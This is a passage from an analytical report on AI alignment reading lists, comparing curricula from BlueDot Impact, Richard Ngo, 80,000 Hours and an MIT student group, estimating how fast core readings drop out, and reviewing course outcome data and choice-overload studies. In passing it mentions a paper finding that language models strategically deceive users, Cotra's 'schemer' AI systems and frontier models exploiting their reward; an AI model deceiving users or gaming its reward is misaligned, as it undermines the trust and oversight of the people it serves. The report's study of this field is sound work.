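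The remaining explanation is that curators keep a text because they can't find a better one, which certainly happens. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) names the four readings that participants in BlueDot Impact's course liked least. BlueDot removed one, an article about the chip maker Nvidia, and had put out a call for better alternatives to another, an introduction to interpretability. It had already looked for replacements for the other two, advice on getting feedback and a paper on trends in computing power, but had found nothing better that taught the same points. BlueDot wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight because it thought there was no good alternative.

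None of those readings is a standard text, so Jones's account shows only that a course can keep a weak reading when there is no better one. There is more direct evidence that a lack of alternatives helped Ngo's report. He wrote it because he thought the existing arguments were inadequate, and a commenter was relieved to finally have something to link to. The report had few alternatives in 2020, but that is no longer a good reason to assign it, because AISafety.info now links to dozens of introductions to the same subject. The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano is harder to replace, because a curator who wants to include their disagreement has to use what they wrote.

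The evidence suggests that being early mattered a great deal. Several of these texts appeared when there was little else to assign, and once a course's organisers had built exercises and discussion questions around them, they had a reason to keep them.

### What the newer general lists are for

The 2025 selection from 80,000 Hours contains none of the seven. It opens with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The next two texts are *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives soon because AI systems take over AI research, and *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI is much closer than many people expect.

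By my count, based on the curators' summaries, five of the eleven readings are mainly about the speed of AI progress. They are *AI 2027*; *Situational Awareness*; Ege Erdil's case that AGI is probably decades away; a discussion between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how fast AI will change society; and a study of whether companies will have enough electricity and chips to keep building larger systems until 2030.

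The older texts have little on any of this. In *Four Background Claims*, Soares writes that MIRI's researchers have no strong beliefs about when machines will overtake people, beyond expecting it within a century or so. None of Ngo's four premises includes a date. Someone could read all seven standard texts without learning whether to expect AGI in five years or fifty. A reader of only the three opening pieces on the newer list might expect AGI very soon but still wonder why a company can't just train its system to behave.

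So the forecasts are mostly not about alignment, and 80,000 Hours seems aware of this gap in its list. It warns that Aschenbrenner may underplay how hard it is to align AGI. It also includes Joe Carlsmith's paper on why AI systems might try to disempower people, and mentions Cotra's guest post in Holden Karnofsky's series, which is about the difficulty of alignment. But Carlsmith's paper is eighth on the list, Cotra's post is only one article in a series, and readers who want more on technical safety have to follow a link to another page.

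Three of the other readings cover questions that the standard texts mostly leave out. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that, even without any scheming by AI systems, people could lose control if political and economic institutions slowly stopped serving them. Another is about whether some AI systems might soon be conscious and deserve moral consideration. The list ends with an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, who was also the first author of *Concrete Problems*.

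The closest competitors to the older texts are on AISafety.info, where most of the top recommendations after Soares's post are surveys by several authors, such as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. These surveys cover why advanced AI might be dangerous, so a curator could use one in place of Bostrom or Ngo. Using *AI 2027* instead would leave a gap in the argument. But a beginner with ten hours to spare may read only the forecasts, in which case the older texts still lose a reader.

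### What critics say is missing

Some readers complain that the lists are almost entirely about AI and say little about the human values it is supposed to be aligned with. Psychologists and other social scientists have studied those values for decades, and one commenter suggested adding books such as Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*. Others replied that the field is nowhere near needing a detailed account of human values, because researchers are still trying to keep models from deceiving them. The commenter answered that nobody can say what deceptive alignment is without knowing what genuine alignment would look like.

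The defenders are right that a robot claw that only appears on camera to grasp a ball is a problem whatever people value. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* begins its case with the mistakes people make when judging a model's behaviour, and psychologists know a lot about those mistakes. A reading on human judgement would be easier to justify than a general introduction to moral psychology.

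Another complaint is that safety researchers are naive about power. One critic wants newcomers to learn how political staff influence decisions and which laws the authorities enforce, and suggests reading the news until they can predict the next headlines. A sceptic did not see how reading about governance would help solve technical alignment. Both could be right, because newcomers who hope to advise a government need to understand politics, while those who study the inside of neural networks can probably learn about it later.

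The absence from these lists of AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and unfair automated decisions, may have more to do with how researchers are organised. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors within the same field. When they paired safety researchers with ethics researchers, 16.9% of the pairs could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random. However, about half of the authors in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

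Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and exclusion, and the safety papers with badly specified systems and a lack of monitoring. Both raised concerns about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The two sets of papers have grown more alike over time, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar.

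Neither team studied reading lists, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, which make up much of what the lists assign. So the two papers can't show that curators ignore ethics research, but they make it plausible that a curator who works in safety has few colleagues who would suggest any. The lists are consistent with this. None of 80,000 Hours' eleven readings is mainly about discrimination or fairness. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, but set it aside to concentrate on accidents.

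A curator could begin with a problem that both fields study, such as distributional shift. The cleaning robot on the factory floor illustrates it, and ethics researchers have asked whether a system that treats groups fairly will still do so when the data change. One short reading on that question would fit into an existing week. It might also spare newcomers some of the hostility between the fields, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think can confuse and alienate them.

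The most serious omission is good arguments against the risk case. One person who had worked through AGISF readings wanted more such arguments, and had heard that Stanford's student group added some to its own version. AISafety.info keeps its counterarguments in a separate document. Soares answers six opposing views in his post, but he names a proponent of only one, the economist Robin Hanson. He also chose and worded the views himself, and objections are usually weaker when summarized by someone who believes the case they oppose.

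Stronger material exists. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) looked for weaknesses in Bostrom's two theses from four directions, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) and the messiness of human motivation. 80,000 Hours deserves some credit for including Erdil and Narayanan, but their disagreement with the other authors is largely about how fast AI will advance, and someone who expects AGI in 2060 may still think that alignment will be very hard.

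The curators' best reply to all these critics is that beginners have little time. The readings took some of BlueDot's participants longer than the course had estimated, and Jones reports that the team removed core readings from the heaviest sessions. Adding the missing subjects as optional texts would not achieve much, since BlueDot's further readings were rarely opened by more than twenty participants. Anything new therefore has to replace a core reading.

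That is a fair defence of leaving out any one subject, but it also means curators should have to justify what they keep. The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano takes an hour and a quarter, about as long as all the core readings in the first week of Ngo's 2022 edition. A course with room for it could spend half that time on someone who thinks they are both wrong.

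## How quickly the lists go out of date

A curator has to keep reconsidering the core readings, because alignment researchers study systems that change every few months. A text that was a good choice in 2022 may mislead someone who reads it in 2026. Ngo's curriculum is the best case to study because several of its editions and successors are still online, and comparing them shows roughly how fast a maintained list changes.

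### Four ways a list ages

Reading lists also go out of date when links break or pages move. BlueDot Impact used to run its courses on several websites, including AI Safety Fundamentals and Biosecurity Fundamentals. It later merged them into one, partly so that its staff wouldn't have to copy changes from site to site. Past participants kept their access, but links to the old sites now depended on BlueDot to redirect them.

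Even a working link can lead to the wrong place. In a December 2024 post, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered*, Adam Jones of BlueDot linked to "session 5" of the alignment course for material on mechanistic interpretability. In a later BlueDot Impact outline, Unit 5 is about robustness, unlearning and control, and interpretability is Unit 6.

A list's claims about AI systems also become outdated as new systems appear. In the notes to his 2022 edition, Ngo wrote that the agents of the time probably could not deceive deliberately. A year later Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, published *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. The paper is now a core reading in *Week 2* of the curriculum from MAIA, the MIT student group.

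Forecasts can go out of date even faster. One of Ngo's core readings summarised a report by Ajeya Cotra on when AI might transform the world. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) reports that in 2022, the year of Ngo's edition, Cotra moved her median estimate from about 2050 to about 2040.

A list may also lack a topic that researchers have started to take seriously. In June 2024 BlueDot added a session on adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to make a model misbehave), machine unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and AI control. BlueDot Impact (2024) explains that control had been in the governance week, where it was a little out of place, and that the course had nothing on the other two, although researchers were actively working on them and participants had asked about them. Scheduling also played a part, since BlueDot wanted eight sessions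 instead of seven to match its other courses.

Lists also lose topics. Agent foundations was part of the last week of Ngo's course in 2022 and became an alternative to the governance week in early 2023. By October 2024, it was one of three areas Jones listed as missing from the course. The others were developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training, and shard theory, which treats an agent as driven by many context-dependent influences rather than one goal.

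A text's framing can become dated even if its claims are still true. AISafety.info warns that some of its introductions are more than five years old and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, from 2014, focuses little on modern deep learning. It still lists the book, which is reasonable because much of Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on how people build AI. But a beginner who has read only Bostrom may have trouble with a paper about the goals a model happened to learn in training.

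Newcomers notice a dead link at once, but a missing topic or an outdated framing is much harder for them to spot, because recognising it takes the knowledge the list is supposed to provide.

### How many core readings survive

The survival share of an edition is the fraction of its core readings that are still core readings in a later edition. If a list had ten core readings and seven of them are still core a year later, the share is 0.7. Suppose that curators are equally likely to drop any reading at any time. The survival share S after t years then depends only on the half-life h, the time it takes for half of the readings to disappear:

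S = (1/2)^(t/h), which gives h = t / log₂(1/S)

A share of one quarter after two years means a half-life of one year, because the list has halved twice.

The counts in the table are this report's own and follow the same rules as the overlap comparison for what counts as one work. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* stands in for the 2021 edition of AGISF. It is an undated adaptation, so its compilers, rather than Ngo, may have made some of the changes in the first two rows.

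The readings for the early 2023 edition come from a list published by Reynolds, a facilitator. The first week matches *Unit 1* in BlueDot Impact's own archive. The count includes both options for the last week, as well as the readings Reynolds marks as advanced, because BlueDot's archive lists them among the main resources. It leaves out Ngo's careers guide, since careers had moved to a separate unit that Reynolds doesn't cover. Leaving out the guide reduces the 2022 total from 36 to 35.

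For the 2024 course, the count uses the unit on what alignment is (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*). For the current course, Technical AI Safety, it uses the 25 core readings in the opening unit (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*), the training unit (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*) and the interpretability unit (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*). The other units cover evaluations, limiting harm and careers. Ngo's edition had little on evaluations or limiting harm, so few of its readings are likely to be in these units.

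| Earlier edition | Later edition | Still core | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (adapted copy) | 2022 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 |
| 2021 (adapted copy) | Early 2023 | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | Early 2023 | 26 of 35 | 0.74 |
| Early 2023, first three units | 2024 | 3 to 13 of 23 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| 2024, Unit 2 | Current, three units | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |
| 2022 | Current, three units | 0 of 35 | 0 |

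The fourth row is a range because BlueDot split up the old material. Of the 23 works in the first three units of the early 2023 course, Unit 2 of the 2024 course lists three as core readings and ten as optional ones. The other ten are not in that unit but could be core readings elsewhere in the course. The table leaves out the autumn 2025 list from TAISI in Toronto because it is nearly a copy of BlueDot's course, and including it would count BlueDot's choices twice.

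The 2021 and 2022 editions are about a year to a year and a half apart, which gives a half-life of nine to 14 months. Ngo's 2022 core includes a paper he first posted in August 2022, so that edition came at most about six months before the February 2023 round. A share of 0.74 over six months gives a half-life of about 14 months.

As a rough check, the derived list from spring 2025 in the overlap comparison still had seven of his 36 core readings after nearly two and a half years, which again implies a half-life of about one year. The dates are too uncertain for a more exact estimate, but this one fits all of these comparisons.

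At that rate, about three of Ngo's 35 readings would still be core in 2026. None of them is core in the three current units, which is slightly fewer than the formula predicts but unsurprising because three units are only about half a course.

So a course's reading list gives people common reading mainly if they take the course at about the same time. Two people who took it two years apart would share about a quarter of the earlier person's core readings. Ngo's 2022 edition of AGISF shares no core readings with these units of BlueDot's current course, and none with 80,000 Hours' eleven readings.

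### Which texts last longest

A low survival share doesn't prove that the readings had become outdated. Ngo and BlueDot dropped nine of the 35 readings between the 2022 and early 2023 editions, and hardly anything in them can have become false so quickly. For two of them, the new edition had another text on the same subject. Scott Alexander's post on the biological anchors forecast replaced Holden Karnofsky's, and a paper on goal misgeneralization by Rohin Shah and others replaced one by Langosco and others. *The Bitter Lesson* and a post on problems with debate became optional.

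Another of the nine, OpenAI's post on training language models to follow instructions, is a core reading in the MIT group's 2026 curriculum. The survival share therefore measures how much curators change a list, for whatever reason. Some changes must come from taste or feedback on which explanation participants understood better.

The next table follows six texts through the same editions. "Not listed" means that a text is missing from the units in the count.

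| Text | 2021 (adapted copy) | 2022 | Early 2023 | 2024 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Not listed | Optional | Core | Core | Core |
| Soares, *Four background claims* | Not listed | Core | Core | Core | Not listed |
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | Core | Core | Core | Optional | Optional |
| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* or the matching chapter | Core | Core | Core | Optional | Not listed |
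| Ngo, *AGI safety from first principles* | Core | Core | Core | Optional | Not listed |
| Krakovna and colleagues, *Specification gaming* | Optional | Core | Core | Optional | Not listed |

Plain explanations of why alignment might be hard last longest. Cotra's article compares people training an AI system to an eight-year-old who has inherited a fortune and must hire an adult to manage it. Some candidates are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who want approval, and some are "schemers" who want the money. None of this depends on which model is the newest, so the article needs little revision. The machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's study liked it less than most of the other texts, but BlueDot has kept it as a core reading longer than any other text in the table.

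Jones found that few people opened BlueDot's further readings, so for most participants, making a reading optional must have a similar effect to removing it.

Demonstrations of what AI can do go out of date faster. In 2022, Ngo's optional week on machine learning included a core video of OpenAI's Codex writing a simple game. He called Codex one of the most impressive deep learning models yet. By early 2023, the video was optional.

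Newer texts on safety techniques also replace older ones, though the technique itself often stays on the list. The 2018 paper that proposed debate was a core reading in the first three editions. *Unit 2* of BlueDot Impact's current course omits it and offers three newer texts on debate as optional readings. The opening unit has a new introduction to specification gaming and a report on recent frontier models that exploit their reward.

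The MIT group's list has a similar pattern. Its week on outer alignment still begins with the 2020 post on specification gaming, while all four core readings in its week on oversight and control are dated 2024 or 2025. One exception is *Zoom In*, an interpretability article from 2020, which is still a core reading in *Unit 4* of another BlueDot Impact alignment course. It introduces the idea of looking for circuits inside a network, and a good first explanation of an idea can remain useful after the results published with it are out of date.

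BlueDot Impact's current course, *Technical AI Safety*, probably makes the older arguments look more short-lived than they are. On the course page, the organisers strongly recommend taking another course, AGI Strategy, first, and some of the general case for risk may have moved there. A fair comparison with Ngo's edition would have to include both courses.

### How BlueDot revises its courses

Although the June 2024 round began only three months after the March one, BlueDot replaced some readings and updated exercises to keep up with the field. It planned to keep making changes from week to week as participants and facilitators sent feedback. It also dropped the optional introductory week, because people had confused it with their icebreaker session, and moved the essential parts into week 1.

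Otherwise BlueDot left the course unchanged, because participants had liked the March version and the team was small. That seems sensible, since a course that replaced everything each quarter would lose readings that teachers had learned to teach.

By 2025 BlueDot no longer thought small revisions were enough. BlueDot Impact (2025) says the turning point was o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024, whose results in coding and mathematics surprised even experts. The organisation concluded that its courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming". It interviewed more than fifty people in AI safety about how soon AI might pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, and how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread.

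The experts most worried about malicious users tended to favour central government control of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power tended to favour decentralised development and a more resilient society. BlueDot adopted "defence in depth" rather than choosing between them. This means using several independent layers of protection that make up for one another's failures, as the backup systems in a nuclear reactor do. BlueDot's five layers are preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what models can do, withstanding attacks, and adapting to a world with AGI.

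BlueDot therefore planned several courses instead of one main introduction. A two-hour starter course would come first, then parallel courses on strategy, governance, defensive engineering and technical safety, and later some advanced ones. BlueDot planned to launch them over the year starting in late 2025.

The redesign is good evidence that the people who know this curriculum best thought it had fallen behind, but weaker evidence that individual readings were out of date. BlueDot complained mainly about coverage, and it now wanted to train treaty negotiators and cybersecurity specialists as well as alignment researchers. The old course could have been too narrow for that purpose even if everything in it was still accurate.

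BlueDot has kept rearranging the technical course since then. The unit on detecting danger comes before the one on understanding AI in the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, but after it in the outline in *Unit 4*. The same three readings on human feedback appear under "Teaching AI right from wrong" in one copy of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* and under "RLHF and its limits" in another. These changes are harmless for someone taking the course, but a teacher who tells students to read "Unit 4" can't be sure what they will find.

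### Other methods of upkeep

BlueDot can revise so often because it has staff and a new group of participants every few months. Most maintainers have neither, and they use methods that take less work. The table compares four approaches. The last two columns are this report's assessment, since nobody seems to have tested the methods against each other.

| Method | Example | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
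|---|---|---|---|
| Revision for each round of a course | BlueDot's alignment course | Readings that confuse people, new topics | Changes between rounds |
| Scheduled sweeps | AISafety.com | Dead links, closed courses | Outdated content inside a list |
| Updates on request | Nonlinear's spreadsheet | Gaps that experienced readers notice | Anything that nobody reports |
| A note pointing to a newer list | Ngo's 2022 edition | The age of the whole list | Later changes to the newer list |

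AISafety.com's maintainers used to make changes as they heard about them. They have since added a schedule for reviewing the whole database behind each resource page, and they still make urgent corrections immediately. Scheduled reviews are a good way to find courses that have closed. But the site is mainly a directory, and checking that a reading list still exists doesn't show whether its readings are out of date. A reviewer would have to open the readings to find out, which would be a lot of work with 24 entries on the self-study page alone.

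Relying on readers' reports, as Nonlinear did with its spreadsheet, requires little work from the maintainer, and a researcher may well spot a gap that a volunteer would overlook. But beginners depend on the spreadsheet most, and they can't report that a reading is missing if they have never heard of it. Requests also tend to make a list longer, because people are more likely to suggest additions than removals.

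The easiest way to deal with an outdated list is to stop maintaining it and direct readers to a newer one. Ngo's 2022 document opens with a notice that it is archived and obsolete, and a link to the 2023 curriculum. One AI governance syllabus, assembled from several older reading lists, has a blunter note at the top, which describes it as pretty old and not that good and recommends a newer syllabus. Part of the old syllabus is still labeled as in flux.

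A note like this takes a minute to write and probably does more for newcomers than a half-hearted revision, but it can go out of date too. The 2023 curriculum that Ngo promised in his notice is now in BlueDot's archive, and BlueDot has redesigned the course at least twice since.

Copied lists are the hardest to keep current. In autumn 2025, the Toronto group TAISI used headings for weeks 3 to 8 that matched the unit titles of BlueDot Impact's 2024 course, which is still online. BlueDot was already planning to replace its courses by then. It may have encouraged copying unintentionally, since its course pages ask readers to create a free account to unlock the full content.

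### Which lists carry a date

Dates would help readers with all of these methods, but many lists don't have them. Of the five editions in the survival table, only the one from early 2023 has its year in the title (own count). BlueDot's archive calls it "AI Alignment (2023)", and Reynolds names the quarter. The adapted copy of the 2021 edition has no date. Ngo's 2022 document has no year in its title, though the archive notice makes its age fairly clear. BlueDot gives no year in the outline of the 2024 course or on the page for the current one.

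MIT AI Alignment labels its curriculum by term, which makes changes easy to follow. The week after the introduction to machine learning was called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" in the spring 2026 edition and is called "Trends & Timelines" in the summer 2026 edition, with the same description. The group also puts the year after many of its readings, so a student can see that the post on specification gaming is from 2020 and expect the examples to be old. BlueDot's unit pages give only titles, and participants have to open a reading to find out how old it is.

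A recent date at the top of a list shows only that someone edited the page. A curator who fixes one link in 2026 could change the date without rereading anything. A list would be more useful if it gave the year each reading was published and the year someone last checked that it was still worth assigning. For a course with 36 core readings, that would take an extra column and perhaps a weekend of rereading each year.

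### Would fewer lists be fresher?

Fewer lists would save labour. If a thorough revision takes one person a week, revising fifty lists takes nearly a year of work, much of it spent finding the same new papers. BlueDot gave a similar reason for merging its websites.

The lists themselves also provide some evidence that they go out of date quickly. BlueDot revised the most widely used curriculum after three months. The adapted copy of the 2021 edition still requires a post that Ngo made optional that same year.

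But a widely used list can also go unrevised. BlueDot mentions in a footnote that before March 2024 its alignment course had last run in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. For a year, the best-known introduction to alignment had no new round to prompt a revision. AISafety.info's list of courses includes a summer 2023 curriculum from the Harvard and MIT student groups and links to another for that autumn. The student groups could update their readings without waiting for BlueDot, though the later readings weren't necessarily better.

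Suppose that any list is badly outdated a tenth of the time. With fifty lists that age independently, about a tenth of newcomers would be using an outdated one at any moment. With one shared list, all newcomers would be using an outdated list a tenth of the time. The average newcomer faces the same risk either way, so a shared list is better on average only if pooling effort makes neglect rarer, which it probably would. But when a shared list does fail, it may take longer for someone to notice. Having fifty lists protects newcomers less than one might expect, because many are copies, and a group that copied an outdated curriculum can't correct it.

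The number of lists may matter less than whether someone has a reason to revise each one. The most actively maintained lists here, from BlueDot and MIT, belong to courses that run repeatedly, so their organisers have deadlines and participants who complain when a reading is confusing. The adapted copy and the old governance syllabus have no such pressure. This is a small sample, and organisations that can run a course repeatedly also tend to have more money and people. Still, it suggests that merging fifty neglected lists into one would achieve little if the new list were neglected too.

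Removing copies and retiring abandoned lists looks like a safer way to get more current readings. A student group that mainly wants current readings can link to BlueDot's list, but has to accept the changes in unit order. A group that needs a stable syllabus for one term could copy the list, put the term in the title, and delete the copy or add a note when the term ends.

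## Whether lists help or confuse newcomers

Keeping a list current is worth the effort only if newcomers learn more with it than they would without it. People who say that reading lists help, or that there are too many, could mean any of three things: that a curated list is better than none, that a short list is better than a long one, or that one list is better than a choice of many. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for the others. For example, if a hundred people loved a course's readings, that is some evidence that lists help, but it doesn't show that there should be fewer of them.

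| Question | Comparison that would answer it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is a list better than none? | Similar people with and without a list | BlueDot's participants, who all had one |
| Is a short list better than a long one? | Two lengths of the same list | Use of BlueDot's optional readings, and attendance after it added a session |
| Is one list better than many? | One list against a choice of several | Experiments on choice, mostly between consumer goods |

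### What BlueDot measured

BlueDot Impact seems to have published more data about its participants than any other organisation that teaches alignment. In its March 2024 course, according to Jones, participants gave the core readings an average of 4.35 out of 5 over 6,118 ratings. All the course's resources together averaged 4.27 over 8,400 ratings, so the 2,282 ratings of non-core resources must have averaged about 4.06 (own calculation). Participants therefore broadly agreed with BlueDot about which texts were best. But they could only rate what they had opened, so the ratings of later readings exclude people who had already left the course.

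Most of the very low ratings came from people who found a text too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers. Someone who favors having many lists could take this as a sign that one list can't suit everyone. Jones thought it meant the level was about right, and he saw no need to split the course by technical skill because there were so few of these ratings.

At the end of the course, BlueDot asked everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out, what they found most valuable. In 63% of responses people praised the resources and exercises, in 50% the group discussions, and in 20% the facilitators. One person wrote that with "so much content out there", the curated reading lists were extremely helpful. This is fairly direct testimony that a list is better than none. But the 63% covers exercises as well as readings, and people who drop out of a course are usually less likely to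 answer a survey about it.

Attendance may be better evidence, since it takes more effort to keep coming than to click on a rating. In March 2024, 74% of participants attended the last learning session, compared with an estimated 44% in March 2023. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives the figures for the next round. The two reviews give slightly different figures for March 2024, so the table shows both.

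| | March 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | About 44% | 74% or 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |

None of these figures isolate the effect of the reading list. BlueDot selected the participants from a pool of applicants, put them in small groups with a facilitator, and expected them to meet every week. It changed many of the readings between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, but it also added a role-play about AGI and a session in which people tried to break real AI models, and shortened the learning phase. The 44% is also only a best estimate, because BlueDot lacked good records of its earlier courses.

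Changes unrelated to the reading may have led to the increase in projects. For the June round, BlueDot kept people in the same groups when they moved on to their projects. It also gave them templates, regular check-ins and examples of good work. Jones thinks these changes may explain why more people stayed for the project phase.

Jones also compares BlueDot's attendance with completion rates for eight-week online courses, which are usually between 2% and 15%. Those courses have a syllabus too, so much of the gap must come from something other than a curated list, probably the selection of participants and the weekly meetings. A software engineer writes in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the discussions made the material stick in a way that reading alone doesn't, and that the schedule kept the work on track through a busy few weeks.

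*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a programme, TARA, that took a bond of 150 Australian dollars from each participant. Those who attended at least ten of the 14 in-person sessions and completed a project got 165 dollars back. A high completion rate under those terms would be very weak evidence that TARA had picked good texts.

People can also complete a course without understanding it. Jones assessed understanding in the June round informally, from interviews, exercises and projects. Most of the people BlueDot interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques, but participants commonly failed to grasp how much damage a catastrophe could do. The ratings partly reflected this, since the session on what alignment is was the only one whose resources did not average above 4. But the session on interpretability had the highest ratings and drew the most complaints, several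 from people who found its readings very hard. Perhaps the people who gave up on those readings never rated them.

BlueDot Impact does not seem to have published comparable figures for 2025 or 2026. In 2026 it says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. Some of them would surely have found such work anyway, and the 25% figure excludes everyone who didn't graduate. BlueDot now offers the same technical course over either six days or six weeks. Completion rates for the two versions would give some idea of how much the format matters when the reading list stays the same, although people choose whichever version suits them.

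### Longer and shorter lists

Since BlueDot's further readings rarely had more than 20 readers each, Jones concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core. But he cautioned that these few readers might be the most engaged participants, and that some people may read an optional text without marking it as read.

Most participants seem to have ignored part of a long list. That wastes the curator's time but probably does readers little harm, because the course marks what they can skip. A long page that doesn't mark the essential readings is harder for beginners, who have to work out for themselves what to ignore.

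Extra required material may do more harm. In the March survey, 3% of responses included complaints about the workload or the estimated reading times. A session BlueDot added in June made the course a week longer, and Jones thinks this probably reduced attendance. This is the closest thing to a test of length, but it is a weak one, because attendance fell only from 71% to 67%, barely more than the gap between Jones's two figures for March.

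80,000 Hours published a short list and a long one about a month apart. The short one has eleven selected readings and is meant to spare people from too much material. The long one, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, has 67 resources under eight headings and is for people who already want to do technical research and need to know how to start. Nineteen of its entries are fellowships or organisations, and only four describe the alignment problem (own count). One of those four, Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI, is also on the short list.

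Few people would read the longer page from top to bottom. Someone who wants a fellowship can go straight to that heading, so the page's length isn't a problem for them. The page works less well for a beginner who doesn't know which heading to look under, and its first entry, AISafety.com, leads to another 24 courses and lists.

### Reports of being overwhelmed

Curators often say that newcomers have too much to read. 80,000 Hours tells readers who feel overwhelmed that they are "not alone". *Reading and Courses* states a preference for ten things people will use over a hundred they will bookmark and forget, and warns, "Don't binge this page". It lists 17 entries (own count) and advises readers to pick the one or two that match their situation.

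These reports are weak evidence. Curators have a reason to say that readers need help, because they are offering it. They also hear mostly from people who ask for advice, and seldom from those who picked a list and started reading. The cause of readers' trouble is often unclear too. 80,000 Hours is addressing people who feel overwhelmed by trying to understand how AI could affect their lives, and their main difficulty may be the subject itself. Having two lists to choose from instead of fifty may not make someone feel better if they are bewildered by the prospect of AI takeover.

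Newcomers' own accounts have the opposite bias. People who write about a course have usually finished it and liked it, while people who open a directory, feel lost and leave have little to write about. Accounts of any kind are also rare. Most people who take a BlueDot course start with AGI Strategy, yet a commenter on *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course* called that post the only first-person account of the course they had found.

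The testimony makes it plausible that some newcomers struggle with the amount of material, but it can't show how many do or whether they would have learned more from a single list.

### Research on choice overload

Nobody seems to have compared newcomers who received one alignment reading list with newcomers who had to choose among several. Psychologists have studied for decades the more general question of whether having more options makes people less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they chose, which they call choice overload.

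In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either six or 24 kinds of jam. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but 30% of those who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. When Benjamin Scheibehenne tried to replicate this in a German supermarket, he found no harm from the larger selection.

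Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. Since some experiments tested several conditions, this gave them 63 comparisons. In each, the researchers had varied the number of options, with an average of seven in the small sets and 34 in the large ones. Scheibehenne and colleagues expressed each result as an effect size, d. For an experiment that measured satisfaction, this is:

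d = (average with few options − average with many options) / standard deviation

A positive d means people did worse with more options, and a negative d means they did better. Researchers often call 0.2 a small effect. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so the number of options made practically no difference on average.

However, the results varied more than chance alone would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the variance of the true effects was 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as their model assumes, about 95% of them would be between −0.66 and 0.70 (own calculation). An average near zero is therefore compatible with real harm in some settings and benefit in others. But when the researchers left out the six highest and six lowest results, most of the unexplained variation disappeared, and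 the average stayed near zero.

The review also examined conditions that might explain the differences between studies. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited from having more options, and their effect size for overload was about 0.5 lower than other people's. Published studies tended to find more overload than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals preferred the surprising result. The size of the larger set had no consistent effect.

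Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants and came to a different conclusion. They found that overload is more likely when people have uncertain preferences, the set of options is complex, the decision is difficult, or the goal is to minimise effort. Once they took these four conditions into account, the overall effect of having more options was significant. This result conflicts less with the average of 0.02 than it seems to, because an effect can average close to zero and still be large for people who don't know what they want.

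Zhang and Xu (2021) offer an explanation for the disagreement in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak varies by person and task. If one shopper's satisfaction peaks at 15 options and falls off equally on both sides, an experiment that compares six options with 24 will find no difference, because both are nine away from the peak. A shopper whose peak is at ten will be happier with six, and one whose peak is at 20 will be happier with 24. Averaging many such experiments could easily give an effect near zero even if every shopper can have too much choice.

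### Is choosing a list like choosing jam?

The next table applies Chernev and colleagues' four conditions to newcomers. The examples in the middle column come from Zhang and Xu, and the last column is this report's assessment.

| Condition | Example | Does it fit a newcomer choosing a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain preferences | Not knowing the products | Yes, since a beginner can't yet judge topics or theories |
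| Complex options | No option is clearly the best | Yes for a directory, less so if advisers all recommend one course |
| Difficult decision | A time limit | Rarely, except near an application deadline |
| Goal | Having to choose, not just browse | It depends on why the person is looking |

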